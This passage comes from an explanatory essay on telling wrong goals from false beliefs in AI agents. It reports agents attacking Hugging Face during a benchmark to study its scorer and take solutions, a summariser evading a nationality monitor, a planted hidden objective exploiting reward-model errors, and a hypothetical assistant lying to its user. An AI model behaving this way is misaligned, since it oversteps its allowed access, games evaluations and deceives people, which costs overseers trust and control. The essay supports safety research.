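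| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the last row, the first stage sets red and diamond to 1. A red cross is already worth 1, so the second stage has to add only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. This agent would still choose a red diamond, worth 2.5, over the red cross it has just trained on, worth 2.

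The full model has 57 adjustable settings, which Brown and Young fitted to all 298 agents at once. These settings let some features be learned faster than others, and let training on one feature affect the value of another. Given only an agent's training sequence, the model correctly identified which object the agent reached more often in 87.71% of cases. A version that ignored the order of the two stages did almost as well, at 87.10%, while one given only the last stage scored 77.28%. When Brown and Young rescaled the results to leave out runs in which the agent reached neither object, the three figures fell to 79.03%, 78.58% and 71.69%.

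These percentages come from the same agents used to fit the model, but overfitting doesn't seem to be a serious problem. Holding out a quarter of the training sequences raised the model's average error by only about 1%. When the model was fitted to agents with one stage of training and applied to agents with two, its error was about half that of random guessing.

The model has been tried on only one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. It also assumes that the values of features add up. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed could reverse an agent's colour preference, which no model could predict from the training sequence alone.

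The agents chose consistently, which is good evidence that talk of goals is useful here. For each agent, 24 scores summarise 276 sets of choices, including choices between objects the agent had never seen. This is about as much evidence as an interpretationist could expect from such a small network.

The consistency of these agents' choices is weaker evidence that they had wrong goals and not false beliefs. Suppose an agent wants only red crosses but has poor eyesight. It will mistake a blue cross for a red cross more often than it mistakes a blue ring for one, so its choices will also be consistent. In Brown and Young's model, training on one object raises the value of another to the extent that the network treats the two as similar. We can read the resulting number equally well as how much the agent likes the second object or as how much that object looks like its target.

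The model's success in predicting preferences from training history doesn't show that teleosemantics is right, because a cause can predict something without being part of what that thing is. Where people grew up helps to predict their accents, for example, but an accent is how someone speaks now, and an actor with a different childhood can have the same one. An interpretationist can therefore agree that training caused the agents' preferences. The agents also had consistent preferences involving shapes that never appeared in their training, and it is hard to see how a history of selection could directly give those preferences their content.

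### Earning a reward that nobody offered

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), provides more direct evidence that agents can fail at one task while succeeding at another. In one maze, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. In another, the cheese is nearly always on a dish. The third environment is a version of the keys-and-chests task. The researchers varied how often training included distinguishing levels, such as ones with the cheese away from the corner.

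With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the version with the dish, the threshold was only about 1%. Below these thresholds, the mouse did well on ordinary levels and badly on distinguishing ones. But the same policies still scored high when the researchers measured how often they reached the corner or the dish, using proxy rewards that they had never used in training.

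This can happen even when the reward is correct. Suppose the best possible score on every level is 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that scores 0 on those levels and 1 on the rest will average 0.99. If training stops once a policy's average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop with this mouse. The mouse will score 0 in deployment if every level there is distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

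Their remedy changes which levels the agent trains on and keeps the reward the same. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An adversary, a second part of the training program, searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. The mouse above has a regret of 1 on distinguishing levels and 0 elsewhere, so an ideal adversary would choose only distinguishing levels. The researchers prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its score on any mixture of the available levels is within that same margin of the best possible score.

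Real adversaries are less reliable. All the regret-based methods trained agents to reach displaced cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. The strongest method worked in all three tasks at every positive percentage tested, down to 0.001%, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score. A more practical version estimated that score from the best the agent had achieved on the level. In the task with keys and chests, where agents rarely get a high score by luck, that version did worse than ordinary training. When training included no distinguishing levels, the adversary could help only if the researchers let it create some, for example by moving the cheese.

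The high proxy scores rule out the possibility that the mouse lost its ability to navigate when the cheese moved, but they are consistent with a mouse whose goal is cheese and which expects to find it in the corner, since it would earn the same proxy reward for going there. The mouse's behaviour after it reaches the corner is more informative. If its goal were cheese, it should start looking elsewhere when it finds the corner empty, and the low scores for cheese suggest that these mice rarely did so successfully. That counts in favour of a wrong goal, though a mouse with the right goal would do equally badly if it had never learned to search or to use the cheese's position.

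### Why the difference matters

The obvious remedy for a false belief is better information. If the agent wants the coin but can't recognise it, helping it recognise coins should be enough to make it pursue the coin. If it has a different goal, the same information may have no effect, or may help it pursue that goal more effectively.

Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call. If the assistant wanted to arrange whatever she prefers and just had an outdated idea of her preferences, it would now arrange the call. But its goal is to book restaurants. It knows she prefers a call, and to change her mind it tells her falsely that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. More accurate information about Alice would only make it more persuasive.

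Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a warning from Richard Ngo and colleagues that making systems more capable in new situations could make matters worse if those systems have the wrong goals. A system with a wrong goal may also have a reason to hide it or to resist being shut down. A system that shares our goal but has made a mistake should usually welcome correction, unless it also mistakenly thinks that we are wrong.

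The two kinds of error also leave different traces inside the network. Shah and colleagues suggest that in the worst cases, the system will know its behaviour isn't what its designers intended, and that researchers could look for signs of this knowledge. An honest mistake wouldn't leave such signs, because the system would believe it was doing what its designers wanted.

Retraining often makes it unnecessary to decide whether a system has the wrong goal or is failing to pursue the right one. Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun agent got more coins after only 100,000 further steps of training towards the coin. We can't tell from the improvement alone whether this training changed the agent's goal, taught it what coins look like, or did both. The distinction matters more when retraining is slow or impossible and people can only tell the system something.

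In some systems, correcting false beliefs may reduce both the pursuit of wrong goals and failures to achieve the right ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets to themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. Correcting false estimates makes these agents better at reaching targets and less likely to favour bad ones, because they choose their immediate targets partly on the basis of their beliefs. It wouldn't help if an agent valued a bad target for its own sake and could easily reach it.

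In some cases, there may also be no fact about which error a system has made. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who realises at the office that they have forgotten their keycard. They believe they left it at home, but there may be no fact about whether they believe they left it on the bed. Similarly, different combinations of beliefs and goals may predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about. The paper suggests studying systems that act as well as talk, because their actions can contradict what they say.

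In another example, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten sample conversations in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before doing some arithmetic. When they then asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It may have mistaken 6 for a variable, or it may have learned to ask at least one question before answering. One way to find out would be to tell it that 6 is just a number and that no values are missing. If it stopped asking, it had probably misunderstood the problem. If it kept asking, "ask a question first" would better describe its behaviour.

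## Finding out what a language model is after

A follow-up question might be enough for Gopher, but more capable language models may give unreliable replies. So an auditor has to decide what other evidence to collect and what to believe when the evidence conflicts.

### Where to look

The coding agent discussed earlier might be trying to write working code or only to pass its tests. Suppose a company trained it by rewarding it when the tests passed. To find out which goal it has, an auditor would look in different places depending on the theory of content they used.

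| What fixes the goal | What to examine | What the auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| History | The reward code and the training tasks | Training rewarded passing tests, even when the code had bugs |
| The best interpretation | Choices in altered situations, such as a task whose tests miss a bug | The agent fixes the bug although the tests already pass |
| Use inside the network | The internal states that decide when the agent stops work | A state that tracks bugs has more influence than one that tracks test results |
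| People's intentions | Instructions, and what the company would say about hard cases | The company wants working code |

All four findings could be true of the same agent. On Butlin's theory, the agent aims for the reward for passing tests and wastes effort on the bug. An interpretationist would say it aims for working code.

An auditor can use every kind of evidence in the table without accepting any of these theories. An interpretationist, for example, can use training records to decide which situations to try. The theories matter when the evidence conflicts. If the company mainly wants to know what the agent will do next, the agent's choices in altered situations should count for more than its training record. The record becomes more important for situations the auditor can't stage.

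### Beliefs, desires and actions

Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why language models are harder to interpret than animals. Beliefs, desires and actions form what they call an "intentional triad". If you know two of them, you can reasonably guess the third. For example, if a dog wants food and believes that nobody is watching the table, you can predict what it will do. We know roughly what animals want, so we can work out their beliefs from their actions, but we are often unsure about both the beliefs and the desires of a language model.

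Actions are also less informative when a model only produces text. If a chatbot contradicts itself, we have no obvious way to tell which statement it believes.

Smith and colleagues focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To build a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and three problems make such labels hard to get.

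One difficulty is telling a strategy from a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be tricking its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit. A similar question arises about a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It could have been planning to get around the monitor, or it could have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people.

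Role-play causes another problem. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply, which began "I snap to attention", read like a scene from a novel. When the researchers asked Gemini who was likely to write prompts from this set, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that thinks it is writing fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. (Asking about a prompt's realism could itself make the model suspicious, so this doesn't show what Gemini thought at the time.)

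A prompt may also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it then said that it was Qwen. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas in the secret-agent style of test, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect. The researchers conclude that the original prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was honest rather than a lie.

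They consider five ways around these problems and think that all of them help but none is enough:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intentions. They would still have to find out what it believes and decide whether fiction counts.
- They could take labels from the model's written reasoning. This works when a model spells out its plan, but it labels any unspoken deception as honest.
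- They could train a known belief into a model. They would then have to check that the training had worked, using the same methods as for any other belief.
- They could study what models do in real use. Actions there mean more, but they also have more possible explanations.
- They could build a detector on simple cases and hope that it works on harder ones. It might, but nobody could confirm this without labelled examples of the harder ones.

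### An objective planted on purpose

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted both beliefs and an objective in a model. They first trained it on invented documents about mistakes that reward models make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective. Three of them found it, using methods that included searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour and examining the network with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could use the model only as a customer would, without its weights or training data, and did not find it.

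The researchers judged the teams against their own description of the objective they had tried to train into the model. But the model might instead have learned many separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, with no overall aim.

The best evidence that the model learned more than a list of trained habits is that it also exploited mistakes it had read about but that the researchers had never trained it to exploit. An objective of doing whatever reward models score highly would predict this. The model might instead be imitating what it has read about how AI systems behave. To test this, researchers could give it a new document describing a mistake that reward models make but that AI systems rarely exploit. The model should exploit the mistake if it is pursuing high scores, but not if it is imitating other AI systems.

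If the planting worked, all the theories of content give roughly the same answer, because the model's history, behaviour, inner workings and makers' intentions all point to the same objective. The experiment is therefore a good test of auditing methods, since there is an agreed answer to find, but it can't help us choose between the theories. An objective that emerges by accident may leave conflicting evidence, and no one will have a description of it to check an auditor's answer against.

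### Inferring preferences from choices

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, and several studies in 2026 applied this method to language models. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used medical diagnosis, where a model must weigh the harm of missing an illness against the harm of a false alarm.

They needed to know the model's beliefs as well as its choices. Suppose a model has to say whether a patient is ill, and it puts the probability of illness at p. Saying "ill" makes sense if

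p × (cost of a missed illness) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

If p is 0.2, the choice implies that the model treats a missed illness as more than four times as bad as a false alarm, but if p is 0.5, it implies only that the model treats a missed illness as worse. The preference we can infer from the choice therefore depends on what the model believes.

Yamin and colleagues asked each model for its probability and, separately, for its decision, which could be "ill", "not ill" or to defer. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The researchers assumed Boltzmann-rational choice and worked out which costs best explained the decisions. They also asked the models to state their own costs. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the relevant probabilities, implied the model's actual decision.

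| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its choices | Costs inferred when the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high thinking | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit these decisions. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, and a low cost of deferring will fit such decisions without revealing much about how a model weighs illness against false alarms. Even so, the models' descriptions of their own priorities were poor guides to their choices, much like their predictions about their own behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's tests.

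The last column raises a problem for the method. The added probability was the model's own estimate from a separate conversation, so it should have told the model nothing new. Yet it made the models more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly. Supplying accurate probabilities also changed the inferred costs. When the researchers predicted the benefit of accurate probabilities by changing only the model's beliefs, their predictions correlated weakly and negatively with the actual benefit (−0.26). The correlation was 0.75 when they also used costs fitted to the new decisions, though that fitting would be expected to help. An auditor who tries to correct a model's beliefs may therefore change its apparent preferences too.

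### Do the preferences carry over?

A preference is more useful for prediction if it shows up in more than one task. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game about dividing money. Player A offers player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, they split it as proposed, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A player who cares only about money should offer nothing.

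Most models offered close to half the pot, and its size made almost no difference. The role the prompt gave them often mattered much more. Llama 4 Scout recommended offering about 1% when it was advising player A, but offered about 45% when it played player A itself. When the researchers described the same game as a currency trade, offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero.

This behaviour may be consistent, since a person might share a prize with a stranger and still refuse to give a bank a discount. But "Llama 4 Scout prefers equal shares" is a poor description of what the model will do as a trader.

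Some models' explanations suggest that they may have misunderstood the game. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, defended an offer of 40% partly by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That would be a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here a refusal benefits player A. Phi 4 may have wanted money and made a generous offer because it misunderstood the rules, not because it valued fairness.

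Cook and colleagues also gave models a job-search task. Each day the model received unemployment benefit and a job offer, which it could accept permanently or turn down to wait for a better one. The researchers used its decisions to estimate a discount factor, the γ of the earlier corridor examples. The averages were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.5, a permanent job paying $100 a day would be worth 100 / (1 − 0.5) = $200, or two days' pay. However, the prompt had told the models to maximise their lifetime income, so a model that accepted a poor job too soon may have been bad at this calculation rather than impatient.

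Describing the problem as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised the estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 by 0.46 and lowered Phi 4's by 0.38. The effects of personas didn't carry over well between tasks either. Giving Google's Gemma 3 a fictional character to play accounted for about 65% of the variation in its offers in the division game, but only about 1% of the variation in its job decisions. Most of these models are small by current standards, and the larger ones made more coherent job decisions, so newer models may do better.

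### Preferences and effort

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026) tests whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and their choices were consistent. They then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for imaginary competitions. The models were told each time that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if their entry won. Three language models judged which entries were better.

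On all four tasks, no model wrote reliably better for an outcome it had ranked highly than for one it had ranked low. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't improve the models' work, though telling them to try harder did. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the writing, such as length and vocabulary, and counted how many moved in the direction the judges favoured.

| What the researchers changed | Features that moved in the favoured direction |
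|---|---|
| Told the model to make its best effort | 88.1% |
| Called the model "world-class" at the task | 66.1% |
| Offered an outcome that the model preferred | 52.5% |
| Attached a harmful outcome to winning | 40.7% |

About 50% is what chance would produce. The researchers conclude that choices between pairs of outcomes don't reveal desires that motivate behaviour.

One commenter objected that the models could probably tell the sponsor was fake. The researchers replied that the models' reasoning rarely expressed such doubts, and that the writing did get worse when the same kind of prompt mentioned harmful outcomes. But a model could react to the word "bioweapons" out of trained habit, without believing that anyone would build one.

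A model could also make an equal effort despite having unequal preferences, just as a surgeon may care more about one patient than another and operate equally carefully on both. Developers have good reason to train assistants to work this way, since users wouldn't want the quality of an essay to depend on whether the model approved of the prize. The results are good evidence that these preferences don't affect effort on writing tasks, but weaker evidence that they would have no effect if a model had to choose directly between saving people and saving animals, because that choice is much closer to the original questions.

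Another commenter pointed to a study in which models' reports of their motivation did match their choices. The researchers replied that the models in that study were asked how much they liked certain tasks, and their answers may partly reflect how well they expected to do them.

### Why did the agents do it?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and from Redwood Research studied the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly interested in finding out how the benchmark scored them, rather than stealing answers.

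Most of the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had AI systems examine the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and note every motive each agent expressed.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
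| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI systems had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of other attempts for clues about scoring.

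The agents' beliefs support the emphasis on scoring. Many were confident that their task was impossible, so looking for a proper solution would have made little sense. They had already worked out how to produce the answer the benchmark asked for, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI ran no such check, so submitting the answer would have earned full marks. An observer who knew how the scoring worked but not what the agents believed would have been baffled by their interest in the scorer.

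It is less clear that the agents were acting for themselves. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others, and a few described this as altruistic. One that agreed to give up its remaining chance reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", so it may have thought it had little to lose. Others may have been following instructions. An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, but METR did not investigate this. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them, which fits a habit of exploring better than a plan. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, which is evidence against one innocent explanation, that they thought they had permission.

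The investigators didn't have time to check the AI systems' classifications carefully. They also found that the model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI had withdrawn, so METR couldn't test it in altered situations. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

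The finding about the scorer is plausible, but it may describe a means rather than a goal. Stolen solutions and information about the scorer could both help an agent pass. Predicting what similar agents would do elsewhere depends more on whether these agents wanted to pass, to do the task properly or to help each other.

### Tests before deployment

Developers could test for these goals in a sealed environment, using situations where the goals would lead to different behaviour. Each column below shows what to expect from an agent with only that goal.

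| Situation | Passing the evaluation | Solving the task | Helping other agents | Following other agents' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will score this agent, but others will get scores | Loses interest in the scorer | Keeps looking for a solution | Studies the scorer for the others | Does what they ask |
| It finds a real solution that the scorer will reject | Looks for something else to submit | Submits the solution | Warns the others | Does what they ask |
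| It has passed, and another agent is struggling but hasn't asked for help | Stops | Stops if its own task is solved | Helps | Waits for instructions |
| Another agent gives it work that benefits nobody | Declines | Declines | Declines | Does the work |

A real agent may have several of these goals at once. Testers can then vary how much the agent must give up for each one, for example by making it spend more and more of its own time to help another agent. They should also repeat the tests in different kinds of work, because the division game and the job search show how much can depend on a description.

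Every row requires the agent to believe what the testers tell it. If the agent suspects a hidden scorer, it will behave as if it were being scored, and the testers may wrongly conclude that it cares about doing the task properly. To check for this, they can look for signs of disbelief in its reasoning, or compare its behaviour in the test with its behaviour in ordinary work that really has no scorer.

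Activation editing might also help here. With the maze network, it was unclear whether an edit had changed the goal or only the record of where the cheese was, but this test requires only a change in belief. If testers can find an internal state that tracks whether the agent expects a score, they can switch it off without persuading the agent of anything. They would have to check that the edit changed nothing else, since even adding a probability to a prompt changed the apparent preferences of the models that Yamin and colleagues studied.

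Training records can help testers decide which goals to test for. If an agent often earned reward in training for work that passed but was wrong, "passing the evaluation" deserves more tests than "following other agents' instructions". Developers can also retrain an earlier version of the model without those faulty rewards and see whether the behaviour goes away. This would help identify the behaviour's cause, though not necessarily the model's goal.

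No set of tests can exclude every rival goal, and Friedl and colleagues proved that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty. Developers can still limit the harm from goals they can't rule out. If they can't tell whether an agent's goal is to solve its tasks or only to get a passing score, they can block its access to the scorer and have people check some of its work.
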